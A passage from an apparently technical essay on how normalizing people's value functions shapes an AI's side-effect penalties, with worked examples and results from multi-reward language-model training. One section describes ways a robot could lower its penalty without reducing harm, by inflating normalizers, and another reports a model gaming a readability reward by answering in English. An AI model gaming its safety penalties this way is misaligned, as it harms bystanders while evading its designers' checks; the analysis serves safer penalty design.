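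In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study grid environments where an AI assistant moves boxes to help one user, and the boxes can end up in a bystander's way. They measure the bystander's empowerment, meaning how much information the bystander's actions carry about the future state. The loss is the bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, minus their empowerment with the trained assistant. The bystander was worse off with the trained assistant in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions.

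Yang and colleagues don't need a normalizer for this result, because they only count how often the loss is positive. Scale would matter if the assistant maximized a weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, an objective they mention but don't study. Empowerment at least has a common unit, the bit, but a bit may matter more to someone who has only one left.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) addresses that concern. It combines individual people's power into a population total with a strong aversion to inequality, so that the weight on a person's power approaches zero as that power grows without limit. People with few options therefore get more weight because they have less power, and the method doesn't divide by a gap that might shrink to zero. But this works only because the method measures everyone's power on the same scale from the start, which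 the robot can't do with the values it has learned for Ana, Ben and Carla.

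## The set of outcomes over which a value function is normalized

A normalizer depends on its reference set as well as its formula, so two designers who both divide by the range can still disagree about whether Ana or Ben loses more if they use different reference sets.

### Narrow and broad normalization

Narrow normalization uses only the options available in the present decision, while broad normalization covers all the situations the agent might face. The terms come from Amartya Sen, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord apply them to moral theories in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The philosopher Ted Lockhart had proposed a narrow rule, under which the highest score in each decision is the same for every theory, and so is the lowest.

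Suppose the robot's only options are to do the job or not. Ana's expected value is 10 if it does nothing and 4 if it does the job, so her narrow range is 6. Her expected loss is also 6, so her normalized loss is 1. Ben's normalized loss is 25/25 and Carla's is 1.6/1.6, which are also 1. The penalty is 3, and it would still be 3 if each of them lost a hundredth as much. The robot weighs the penalty against the reward for the job, so a penalty that doesn't increase with the harm defeats its purpose.

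If the robot has a third option, burning the building down, which would leave all three people at 0, the ranges become 10, 50 and 2. The normalized losses from the job become 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80, so its penalty falls from 3 to 1.9, although the job is no safer.

Narrow normalization is easy to compute, and machine-learning researchers use it. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on several rewards at once, such as one for correctness and one for following the required format. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt. The method standardizes each reward within that group by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then adds up the results. If a group has only two responses and they differ on some reward, the standardized scores are always 0.7071 and −0.7071, so a gap of 6 in correctness counts the same as a gap of 1 in format. *OneTrans-GSR*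 (2026), which ranks lists of recommended items, similarly rescales each objective by the best and worst scores among the lists sampled for one request.

### Majority voting and cycles

With two options, the range is the gap between a person's two values, and the standard deviation, the mean absolute deviation and the mean absolute difference are each half of that gap. Dividing by any of these measures leaves only the direction of the person's preference. Everyone who isn't indifferent then counts equally, so the sum rule becomes a majority vote. Dhillon and Mertens argue that evidence of how strongly someone prefers one option to another must come from comparing both with other alternatives, and with only two options there are none.

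Majority votes can go round in circles. Suppose the robot has to leave a scaffold overnight at A, B or C. Three bystanders would each prefer no scaffold, which is the baseline, and they lose these amounts, each in their own unit:

| | Scaffold at A | Scaffold at B | Scaffold at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander 1 (prefers A, then B, then C) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bystander 2 (prefers B, then C, then A) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
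| Bystander 3 (prefers C, then A, then B) | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If only A and B are free, narrow range normalization divides the three people's losses by 1, 2 and 1. The total is 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.5 for A and 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5 for B, so the robot chooses A. By the same calculation, it chooses B over C and C over A, each time by 4.5 to 5.5. If the scaffold starts at C and the robot is offered B, then A, then C on successive nights, it will move the scaffold every night and count each move as an improvement. The maximin rule produces the same cycle, because the largest normalized loss in each pair is 2 for the preferred site and 3 for the other.

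The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* uses these three rankings to introduce the problem of combining individual preferences into a social ordering. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a similar example to prove that every narrow statistical normalization can produce cycles. In their version the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so unequal caring coefficients don't prevent cycles. The cycles disappear only if one person's coefficient is at least as large as the other two combined.

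Fixed normalizers can't produce a cycle, because they give each place the same total whichever other places are free, and those totals can always be ranked from lowest to highest. Normalizing over all three places at once also removes the cycle in this example, since everyone's range is then 2 and the totals tie at 3. But then the robot's preference for A over B depends on whether C is free.

### High and low stakes

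Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider cycles a reason to reject narrow normalization, though not necessarily a decisive one. They put more weight on the objection that a narrow method can't represent one decision as mattering more to someone than another decision does. For example, whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian but a great deal to a Kantian. With bystanders, a narrow method can let two people who would each lose a few seconds outvote a third who would lose the use of the building.

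Language-model training has a related problem. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai et al., 2026) measures a reward's total influence by adding up its squared standardized scores over a batch of prompts. Under idealized assumptions, every group of responses to a prompt contributes the same amount if the reward varies within the group, and the other groups contribute nothing. A reward's influence therefore depends on how often it varies within groups. With eight responses per prompt, a pass-or-fail reward varies in 99% of groups if the model passes half the time, but in only 8% if it passes 1% of the time.

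Zheng and colleagues multiply each reward by the square root of the ratio of the highest such frequency to that reward's frequency, up to a cap. In their experiments, models learned to follow a required format in up to 26% fewer training steps and to keep answers short in up to 65% fewer steps. The same correction would help a bystander whom the robot rarely affects, because narrow normalization otherwise gives more total influence to someone whom every job disturbs slightly. It would not distinguish between that bystander's small and large losses.

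The main argument for narrow methods is that broad ones are hard to compute. To use a broad normalizer, we need to know roughly where an option lies among all possible options, and we often don't. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are looking for a criterion of what is right, not a practical procedure. This doesn't help a designer who needs a procedure now. Still, with a rough broad normalizer, a robot can at least distinguish a broken lift from a flickering bulb, which it can't do with an exact narrow one when there are only two options.

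"Broad" also has more than one meaning. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would take the expected range, or expected variance, over all the sets of options the decision-maker might face. Sepielli suggested using the set of all conceivable options. Whether Ana's or Ben's loss is larger depends on this choice. The table assumes each decision offers a certain number of options, drawn independently at random from the robot's 20 states.

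| Options per decision | Ana's expected range | Ben's expected range | Ana's loss | Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 1.20 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 22.6 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 40.1 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 64.2 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Entire list | 10.0 | 100.0 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Ben's loss is larger when a decision has ten options or fewer, and Ana's is larger when it has more. This is because Ben's extreme states are rare and seldom appear in a small set of options. With two options, the expected range equals the mean absolute difference, one of the measures compared earlier.

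The row for 20 options also applies to a robot that estimates ranges from 20 randomly chosen days. It will see both of Ben's extremes only 40% of the time. In 47% of cases it will see only one and count his loss as 0.50 instead of 0.25, and in the remaining 12% or so his range will appear to be zero. The robot will almost always estimate Ana's range correctly, because both of her levels are common.

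### Choosing the weights

Weighting all states equally is simple, but the result depends on how finely the robot's model divides the world. Weighting them by how often they occur under some policy, such as everyone's usual routine, avoids that problem but makes the weight of a loss depend on how reliable things have been. Ana's value is 0 on half of her days. If a repair cut this to one day in 20, her standard deviation would fall from 5 to 2.18, and an expected loss of 6 would count as 2.75 instead of 1.20. The loss would also count as 2.75 if 19 days in 20 were bad, although the extra weight may seem fair when things usually work, since people build their plans around them. Her range is 10 in all these cases.

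Another option is to leave some outcomes out. In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) compute each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, which consists of the outcomes, including lotteries, where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. They derive this method from six axioms. Adding an outcome that is worse for everybody changes nothing under this method, so a fire that nobody wants can no longer shrink Carla's losses. Kenneth Arrow had called adding up utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over all alternatives "extremely unsatisfactory" because it lacks this property.

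Gonczarowski and Segev describe their unit as the size of the conflict over who gets what, which makes it an odd unit for accidental damage. Suppose everyone in the building wants the lift and the printer to work, and they disagree only about the temperature. If the difference between the two extreme settings is worth 0.5 to Ana and 5 to Ben, dividing by these ranges turns her expected loss of 6 into 12 and his expected loss of 25 into 5. Someone who doesn't mind the temperature has a range of zero on the frontier, a case that Gonczarowski and Segev exclude.

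Impossible outcomes can also distort the comparison. A commenter on *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that one could rig a comparison by adding impossible outcomes that are extreme under one theory and nearly neutral under the other. This would reduce the weight of the first theory's other preferences, much as the wish about Andromeda reduced one neighbor's protection. The commenter also offers the counter-argument that, before we know which outcomes are impossible, a good way of combining preferences shouldn't depend on which ones turn out to be achievable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' choice of weights fits this counter-argument. They use the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities held before any evidence, so that learning doesn't change the comparison. A robot has no obvious prior of this kind, so its designer would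 have to write one.

### Duplicated outcomes

Suppose the robot's list gains 20 copies of one state, in which Ana has 10 and Ben has 50. The expected losses stay at 6 and 25, but most of the normalized losses change.

| Measure of spread | Ana, original list | Ana, with copies | Ben, original list | Ben, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
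| Mean absolute deviation | 1.20 | 2.40 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.63 | 5.13 |

The copies add no new extremes, so the ranges stay the same. Ben's standard deviation falls from 15.81 to 11.18 because all 20 copies lie at his mean. Ana's falls only from 5 to 4.33 because the copies lie at 10, one of her two extreme values. Measured in standard deviations, Ben's loss rises from 1.3 to 1.6 times Ana's.

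Copies can get onto the list unintentionally. If the robot's model starts recording which of 21 posters is on the noticeboard on an ordinary day, one state becomes 21, even if nobody reads the posters. The Alignment Forum post therefore proposes a condition called cloning indifference, which requires that if two options are equally good according to every value function under consideration, removing one of them does not affect the result.

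Duplicates can distort the value functions even before they are normalized. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding near-copies of an answer can change the reward function that a standard method learns from human comparisons. An answer's learned score is closely tied to how often it beats the others on average, and that average depends on which other answers are in the data. Their solution gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. In a test with answers to a single prompt, near-copies affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

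Applying the same idea to the reference set would go too far if it discarded information about how often outcomes occur. If we counted each distinct level of a person's values once, Ben's 18 ordinary states would become one, his standard deviation would rise to 40.8, and his loss would be 0.61, about half of Ana's 1.20. Giving each state a probability distinguishes 18 ordinary days from one ordinary day listed 18 times. If we split a state because of the posters, we also split its probability, so no normalizer changes, but evidence that ordinary days are more common than we thought does raise their total weight.

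### Normalizers that change over time

A robot that recomputes its normalizers as it works may abandon its own plans. In a hypothetical two-stage job that affects a tenant and a courier, the robot divides each person's loss by the value they would have if it stopped work now. At the start, that value is 8 for the tenant and 10 for the courier. In the second stage, the robot will have to reduce either the tenant's value by 1 or the courier's by 2. With the starting normalizers, these losses count as 0.125 and 0.20, so the robot plans to burden the tenant and lays its cables accordingly. The first stage unavoidably lowers the tenant's value to 4. The tenant's loss of 1 now counts as 0.25, more than the courier's 0.20, so the robot switches to burdening the courier and has to lay the cables again.

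One could defend either choice, but not planning one and then predictably switching to the other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give this kind of problem as a reason not to base the weights on current beliefs. A decision-maker might have to choose an option knowing that they would wish afterwards they had chosen differently.

SCALE, the pooled divisor in AUP, also depends on the current state, and the agent learns it. Turner and colleagues prove that if SCALE converges during learning, the scaled reward does too. The reward is then an ordinary function of state and action. An agent can reverse its plan if it plans with the current divisor but later acts with a different one. An agent that maximizes total scaled reward avoids this because it accounts for every later value of SCALE from the start. However, an agent that can predict its future normalizers may also have reason to change them.

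### Lowering the penalty without reducing the harm

AUP partly discourages this because it penalizes gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. If SCALE is 10 and an action raises it to 20, the penalty is 10/10 = 1, before multiplying by λ. Later penalties are then halved, so the action is worthwhile only if they would otherwise have totaled more than 2. A penalty that counts only bystanders' losses doesn't discourage this, because the robot isn't penalized for raising a normalizer.

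The following cases are invented, but each uses a normalizer already described. In every case, the expected losses remain 6 for Ana, 25 for Ben and 1.6 for Carla.

| What the robot does first | Normalizer | Change in normalizer | Change in normalized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys Ana a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 100 to her | Range over possible states | 10 to 100 | 0.60 to 0.06 |
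| Records Ben's values only on his best and worst days, in equal numbers | Standard deviation of recorded states | 15.81 to 50 | 1.58 to 0.50 |
| Fetches a blowtorch, with which it could lower Carla's value to −91 | Gap between the best and worst outcomes it could cause | 9 to 100 | 0.18 to 0.016 |

Suppose the job is worth 0.5 to the robot and only Ana is at risk. Without the ticket, the penalty of 0.60 stops the robot from doing the job. With the ticket, the penalty is 0.06 and the robot does it, although Ana still has a 60% chance of losing everything she has at her baseline. The ticket hardly affects her standard deviation because the prize is so unlikely, but selective recording doesn't affect Ben's range. The blowtorch is the most worrying case because the robot benefits from becoming able to do more damage.

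A robot can also inflate a normalizer unintentionally. Suppose the weights are based on what usually happens in the building, and the robot's accidents raise the share of Ana's bad days from 5% to 50%. Her standard deviation then rises from 2.18 to 5, so each further accident counts for less than half as much as the early ones.

Forbidding every action that raises a normalizer would rule out many harmless actions, because almost anything the robot does shifts some estimate slightly. It is safer to choose the reference set and its weights before the robot starts work, from data that its actions can't affect, and to let someone other than the robot revise them when people's circumstances change. The designer should freeze the list of states but not the normalizers. If the robot later relearns Ben's value function as 5, 0 and 10, a range frozen at 100 would reduce his loss from 0.25 to 0.025.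 Recomputing the range over the same list gives 10 and leaves his loss at 0.25.

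## How the choice of unit changes the sum and maximin rules

Once a formula and a reference set are chosen, the robot has a normalized loss for each of the three bystanders and must combine them. The sum rule adds the losses and the maximin rule uses only the largest, so a change of unit affects the two rules differently.

### Comparable units and comparable levels

Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* introduced the method economists use to work out what information about people's utilities a rule needs. Sen treated a rule as a function that takes everyone's utilities and returns a ranking of the options. If a change to the utilities carries no information, such as measuring all of them in smaller units, the ranking should stay the same.

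Units are comparable between people if it makes sense to say that Ana loses more than Ben, and levels are comparable if it makes sense to say that Ana is worse off than Ben. Either kind of comparison can be possible without the other. For example, a nurse may be sure which of two patients is in more pain without knowing which one a tablet would help more.

| Change to the value functions | Sum of losses | Largest loss | Lowest level |
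|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everyone's values by the same positive number | Same ranking | Same ranking | Same ranking |
| Add a different constant to each person's values | Same ranking | Same ranking | Can change |
| Multiply each person's values by a different number | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Stretch everyone's values along the same rising curve | Can change | Can change | Same ranking |

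Adding up losses requires comparable units across people, and so does minimizing the largest loss. Neither requires a shared zero, because a loss is a difference between two values for the same person, so that person's offset cancels. A maximin rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible requires comparable levels. The unit and offset of each person's learned value function are arbitrary, so the robot would have to fix both before it could compare levels.

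d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved a result in the other direction. They assume that society prefers an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, that its ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two, and that people's names don't matter. If units are comparable and levels are not, the only rule left is the plain sum.

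Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 4 and 0, and another gives them 1 and 3. The ranking doesn't depend on which person gets which utility, so the first option is as good as one that gives them 0 and 4. The ranking also stays the same if we subtract 3 from the second person's utility in both options. This leaves 0 and 1 in one option and 1 and 0 in the other, which differ only in who gets what. The two options are equally good, which matches their equal totals of 4.

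If levels are comparable but units are not, two more conditions lead to leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The conditions are that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, and that the rule doesn't always side with the best-off. Roberts (2006) reviews these results in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* and notes that, without the condition about names, comparable units still lead to a sum, but with different weights for different people. These weights are the same as the caring coefficients.

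A common zero that can shift doesn't help without a common unit. Suppose we may add the same amount to everyone's values and rescale each person's separately. Ana's and Ben's worst states both start at 0. If we add 1 to all values and then multiply Ana's by 5, her worst state is at 5 and Ben's is at 1. Both steps are permitted, so a rule can't rely on the original tie. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that this case gives a rule no more usable information than having no comparisons between people, and that their conditions (leaving out the one about names) then allow only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences decide everything. A fixed zero is more useful, since it is all that the product of people's values requires.

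Minimizing the largest loss uses comparable units but isn't a sum. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because each loss is measured against the baseline, which is a third option beyond the two being compared. The rule also violates the first condition, because it is indifferent between two jobs that harm Ben equally even if one of them also harms Carla slightly.

In one respect this rule needs less information than the sum. It depends only on which of two losses is larger, while the sum depends on how much larger it is. Roberts gives a case in which one person gains more from an option than either of two others loses. That ranking doesn't determine whether the two losses together outweigh the gain. He proves that if a rule may use only the ranking of gains and losses between the two options being compared, it can be a weighted sum only if it counts two people equally and ignores everybody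 else. Other options can help measure the losses. If some further change would make Ana lose exactly as much as Carla stands to lose, we can add Carla's loss to Ana's on Ana's own scale and compare the total with Ben's.

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) disputes how much the theorems exclude. His counterexample is a rule that sets a threshold level of well-being, ranks options by how many people are above it, and breaks ties in favor of the worst-off. This rule uses only comparisons of levels, yet rescaling everyone's well-being along the same increasing curve can change its ranking, since people may cross the threshold. He compares the rule to keeping only rocks above a certain grade on the Mohs scale of hardness, which doesn't require the grades to be evenly spaced. His objection makes room for more rules, but adding Ana's loss to Ben's still requires a common unit.

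### Exchange rates

When every coefficient is 1, a loss of c_i raw units for bystander i adds 1 to the summed penalty, as does a loss of c_j raw units for bystander j, so the robot treats the two losses as equal. With unequal coefficients, it treats a loss of c_i/α_i units for i as equal to a loss of c_j/α_j units for j. Choosing the normalizers therefore sets the rate at which the robot trades one bystander's losses against another's.

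| Normalizer | Units of Ben's loss that count as much as one of Ana's | Units of Carla's loss that count as much as one of Ana's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Range | 10 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 0.57 |
| Own baseline | 5 | 0.20 |

Ben's expected loss is 25 units and Ana's is 6, a ratio of about 4.2. Ben's loss counts for more than Ana's if the exchange rate, the number of his units treated as equal to one of hers, is below 4.2. Normalizing by range or baseline gives a rate above 4.2, so Ana's loss counts for more, while normalizing by standard deviation gives a rate below it, so Ben's does. If Ben's values were expressed in a different unit, every rate except the raw one would change to match.

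The rates lead to these shares of the summed penalty, rounded to whole percentages:

| Normalizer | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 77% | 5% | 32.6 |
| Range | 58% | 24% | 17% | 1.03 |
| Standard deviation | 36% | 47% | 17% | 3.34 |
| Own baseline | 32% | 26% | 42% | 1.90 |

Each of the three people has the largest share in at least one row, so if the robot had time to remove only one person's risk, whose it removed would depend on the normalizer. The sum and maximin rules lead to the same choice, because removing the largest loss reduces the total the most and is the only way to reduce the maximum.

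The last column matters when the robot weighs the penalty against its reward for the job. Switching from range to standard deviation more than triples the penalty for the same risks, so the designer also has to adjust the penalty's overall strength. Multiplying all three normalizers by the same number doesn't change the shares or which of two harmful plans has the lower penalty.

### Two routes through the building

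Now suppose the robot must do the job and can choose between two routes. Route X spares Ben and leaves Ana and Carla with the same risks as before. Route Y spares Ana and Carla and leaves Ben with the same risk as before. Since Y harms only Ben, his loss is both the total loss and the largest individual loss on that route.

| Normalizer | Total for X | Largest loss for X | Ben's loss on Y | Sum rule picks | Maximin rule picks |
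|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 6 | 25 | X | X |
| Range | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.25 | Y | Y |
| Standard deviation | 1.76 | 1.20 | 1.58 | Y | X |
| Own baseline | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Y | Y |

The rules disagree when Ben's loss is larger than Ana's or Carla's alone but smaller than their total. With Ana's loss at 1.20 and Carla's at 0.56, this happens if Ben's normalizer is between 14.2 and 20.8. His standard deviation, 15.8, is in that range. Below that range both rules would pick X, and above it both would pick Y.

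The mean absolute deviation and the mean absolute difference, which measure spread without squaring, put the three losses in the same order as the standard deviation, with Ben's largest and Carla's smallest. Under either measure, Ben's loss exceeds the other two combined, so both rules pick X. When the order stays the same, the maximin rule always gives the same answer, but the sum rule is not guaranteed to, which is Roberts's point about rankings.

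When the robot divides by standard deviations, Carla's risk determines its choice under the sum rule. If her risk were 50% instead of 80%, the total for X would be 1.55 and the robot would pick X. The maximin rule uses only the largest loss, and the scale determines whose loss that is. Carla's risk makes no difference under this rule, because even if she were certain to lose all she has at her baseline, her loss would be 0.70, well below Ana's.

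This can make the maximin rule very sensitive to the unit when two losses are close. Suppose route X put fifty people at risk, each with a loss of 1.5 standard deviations. The maximin rule would still pick X, because Ben's loss of 1.58 on route Y exceeds 1.5, but it would switch to Y if his normalizer were 6% larger. The sum rule would pick Y, because the total loss is 75 on X and 1.58 on Y, and no plausible error in Ben's unit would change that.

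There are also rules between the two. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study a family of averages that runs from the ordinary mean, through a rule based on the product, to the value of the worst-off person. A single parameter, p, selects the rule:

( (1/N) · Σ x_i^p )^(1/p)

Here x_i is the total reward of person i and N is the number of people. The mean corresponds to p = 1, the product rule is the limit as p approaches 0, and the worst-off rule is the limit as p approaches negative infinity. Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can produce a very different policy, so they compute a short list of policies that covers the whole family of rules. In a test based on a health program that must choose whom to contact, for every p, at least one policy on a list of three achieved at least 60% of the best possible score.

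The routes show the same sensitivity. If the robot squares each loss in standard deviations before adding, X totals 1.75 and Y totals 2.50, so squaring is enough to make it choose X, as maximin does. The family of averages works only for strictly positive values, so it needs a zero point and, except for the product, a common unit.

### A caring coefficient inside a minimum

The sign of the values causes a separate problem in Alamdari and colleagues' worst-off rule, where the agent tries to raise the smallest of the products α_i · V_i(s′). A designer who is worried about someone would naturally raise that person's coefficient. This works when values are negative, since someone with a value of −12 and a coefficient of 2 enters the comparison at −24, which makes them more likely to be the minimum. But when values are positive, a larger coefficient makes the person look better off, so they are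 less likely to be the minimum that the agent tries to raise.

In this version of the running example, the robot does the original job after removing one person's risk. The table shows everyone's expected value and the smallest product, first with all coefficients at 1 and then with Carla's at 20.

| Whose risk the robot removes | Ana | Ben | Carla | Smallest product, Carla's coefficient 1 | Smallest product, Carla's coefficient 20 |
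|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 10 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Ben's | 4 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Carla's | 4 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The robot protects Carla when her coefficient is 1, but if we care about her twenty times as much and raise her coefficient to 20, it protects Ana instead. If we first subtract 100 from everybody's values, which changes nobody's preferences, the robot protects Carla with either coefficient.

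Under the maximin rule, the effect of a zero coefficient depends on the sign of the values. If everyone's values are negative, the agent ignores the person with the zero coefficient, but if they are all positive, the minimum is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent ignores everybody. If some values are positive and others negative, a person with a positive value doesn't affect the minimum, whatever positive coefficient they have.

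The problem doesn't show up in gridworlds that give −1 for every step, because all their values are negative. Alamdari and colleagues' worst-case form avoids it by putting one coefficient outside the minimum, where it can't affect who is worst off. The maximin rule about losses also avoids it. Losses are never negative and the rule picks the largest, so a higher coefficient always makes a person more likely to determine the penalty.

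Normalizing levels creates the opposite problem, because dividing a positive value by a large normalizer brings it closer to zero. At their baselines, Ana has 10 and Ben has 50. After dividing by their ranges, 10 and 100, Ana has 1 and Ben has 0.5, so Ben looks worse off.

### Training language models on several rewards

Researchers who train language models on several rewards at once have tested the effect of changing units. Their rewards represent objectives, such as correctness or readability, rather than people. The experiments can therefore show which reward dominates a sum, but not which person's loss should dominate it.

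Most of this work starts from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up, subtract the group's average total and divide by the standard deviation of the totals. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculate the correlation between the result and each reward. If the rewards are uncorrelated with each other, this equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding makes both 0.71. By the same formula, if the three bystanders' values varied independently, the raw total would have a correlation of 0.94 with Ben's values, 0.30 with Ana's and 0.17 with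 Carla's.

In a translation test, a small Llama model had to turn English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Training on the raw sum raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, because the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually all Japanese characters, answering in simple English. With each reward normalized separately, readability reached 0.69 and accuracy 0.66. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the translations from normalized training to the untrained model's in 69% of comparisons, versus 36% for those from raw-sum training.

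GDPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed, also normalizes each reward separately. In one test, a model learned to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. It got the format right 76.3% of the time with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. A third version, which added the raw rewards without dividing by anything, scored 0%. That result is poor evidence about units, because GRPO adds the same raw rewards and did far better. Dividing the total by its spread helps in another way, by strengthening the signal from groups whose responses differ only in format. The comparison between GRPO and GDPO is the fair test of separate normalization, and it shows a gain of about four points.

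*CorrGRPO* (2026) examines the divisor that GRPO uses. In its example with three rewards, the variance of the largest accounts for 91% of the variance of the total, so that reward almost entirely determines the divisor. Like the pooled SCALE in attainable utility preservation, the divisor changes the strength of the whole signal but not the relative weights of the rewards.

Equal spread doesn't guarantee equal influence on the total. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's connection to the total. Suppose Ana's and Carla's values have a correlation of 0.8 because they work on the same floor, and Ben's are independent of both. After dividing by standard deviations, the total has a correlation of 0.84 with Ana's values and with Carla's, and 0.47 with Ben's. This may be double counting when the rewards represent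 objectives, since two of them can measure nearly the same thing, but a sum rule is supposed to count both Ana and Carla even if they want the same lift to keep working.

Adding a reward can also weaken the others. When Zheng and colleagues gave GDPO a third reward, for keeping the reasoning to 16 words, correct formatting fell from 97.1% to 94.4%. With one version of their correction for rewards that seldom vary, it fell only from 97.6% to 97.4%.

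Weights also do not reliably express priorities, even when the rewards share a scale. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, because length was much easier to improve than correctness. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. It raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A robot that gives bystanders equal weights might similarly do most for those who are easiest to protect.

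Some researchers want to keep the differences in spread. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 become nearly the same as scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 after division by the standard deviation, even though the quality gap is ten times larger in the first group. In its diagnostic test, the model improved faster without the division. *DVAO* (2026) normalizes each reward and then weights it in proportion to its standard deviation. The two steps cancel, which leaves the raw differences divided by one pooled number. Using this method for the bystanders would return Ben's share to 77%. In Zheng and colleagues' tool-calling tests, DVAO scored lower than GDPO on format with a smaller model (93.5% against 97.1%) and slightly higher with a larger one (97.0% against 96.6%), so even for objectives, separate normalization doesn't always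 do better.

The maximin rule has a counterpart here too. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, normalize each reward first, because the rewards differ in scale, and then replace the average with a soft minimum:

−(1/k) · ln( (1/M) · Σ e^(−k · Z_j) )

Z_j is the normalized value of reward j and M is the number of rewards. When k is close to zero, the soft minimum gives the average, and as k grows it approaches the lowest Z_j. On a test of answers to health questions, the largest model's best score was 0.254 with the soft minimum, 0.243 with the strict minimum and 0.207 with the average. A medium-sized model reached 0.214 with the soft minimum, 0.190 with the strict minimum and 0.192 with the average.

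One reason to prefer the soft minimum is that it gives less weight to a noisy reward. Montero and colleagues made one reward meaningless by flipping its labels at random half the time. The strict minimum gave that reward 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, and the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times. A robot that follows the maximin rule faces the same risk if it has watched Carla for only a few days, since an error in her value function can make her appear the worst affected and leave Ana and Ben out of the decision.

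## What each normalization assumes about comparing people

Choosing a normalizer means deciding which losses to different people count as equally bad. Under range normalization, falling from their best outcome to their worst is as bad for Carla as for Ben. Under variance normalization, a drop the size of each person's typical variation in value is equally bad for both. Under the simplest form of attainable-value normalization, losing all their prospects is equally bad for both, however good or bad those prospects were.

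These claims imply different exchange rates between Ana's and Ben's losses, so at most one can be right. It helps to test them on a case where most people already have a firm opinion about whose loss is larger.

### A robot in a shared kitchen

Alamdari and colleagues illustrate their approach with a robot chef in a university dormitory. Other students use the kitchen after it, so it should clean up, leave some milk for them and avoid cross-contamination, because some of them have severe allergies. The example has no numbers, but we can add some.

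Suppose three students each care about only one thing in a kitchen. One would die of an allergic reaction if she used a contaminated work surface, another wants milk for breakfast, and the third very slightly prefers the kettle to be on the left of the sink. The robot has a list of ten equally weighted states of the kitchen. The surface is contaminated in one of them, there is no milk in five, and the kettle is on the right in one.

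| Normalizer | Fatal reaction | No milk | Kettle on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range over the ten kitchen states | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation over those states | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Baseline value of the kitchen, measured from its worst state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline value of the rest of the student's life | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |

In the first three rows, a death counts the same as finding the kettle on the wrong side. Each student's value function takes only two values within the kitchen, and dividing by the difference between them removes the only information that distinguishes a death from an inconvenience. Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for how often an outcome occurs, but not for how bad it is. The fatal reaction counts for more than the missing milk only because contamination is rarer. If the milk ran out in one state instead of five, its absence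 would also count as 3.33.

The robot's cooking will certainly use up the milk and has a 10% chance of contaminating the surface. The robot has time either to buy milk or to disinfect. With range normalization, the expected losses are 1 for the milk drinker and 0.1 for the allergic student. With standard-deviation normalization, they are 2 and 0.33. The robot buys milk under both the sum rule and the maximin rule.

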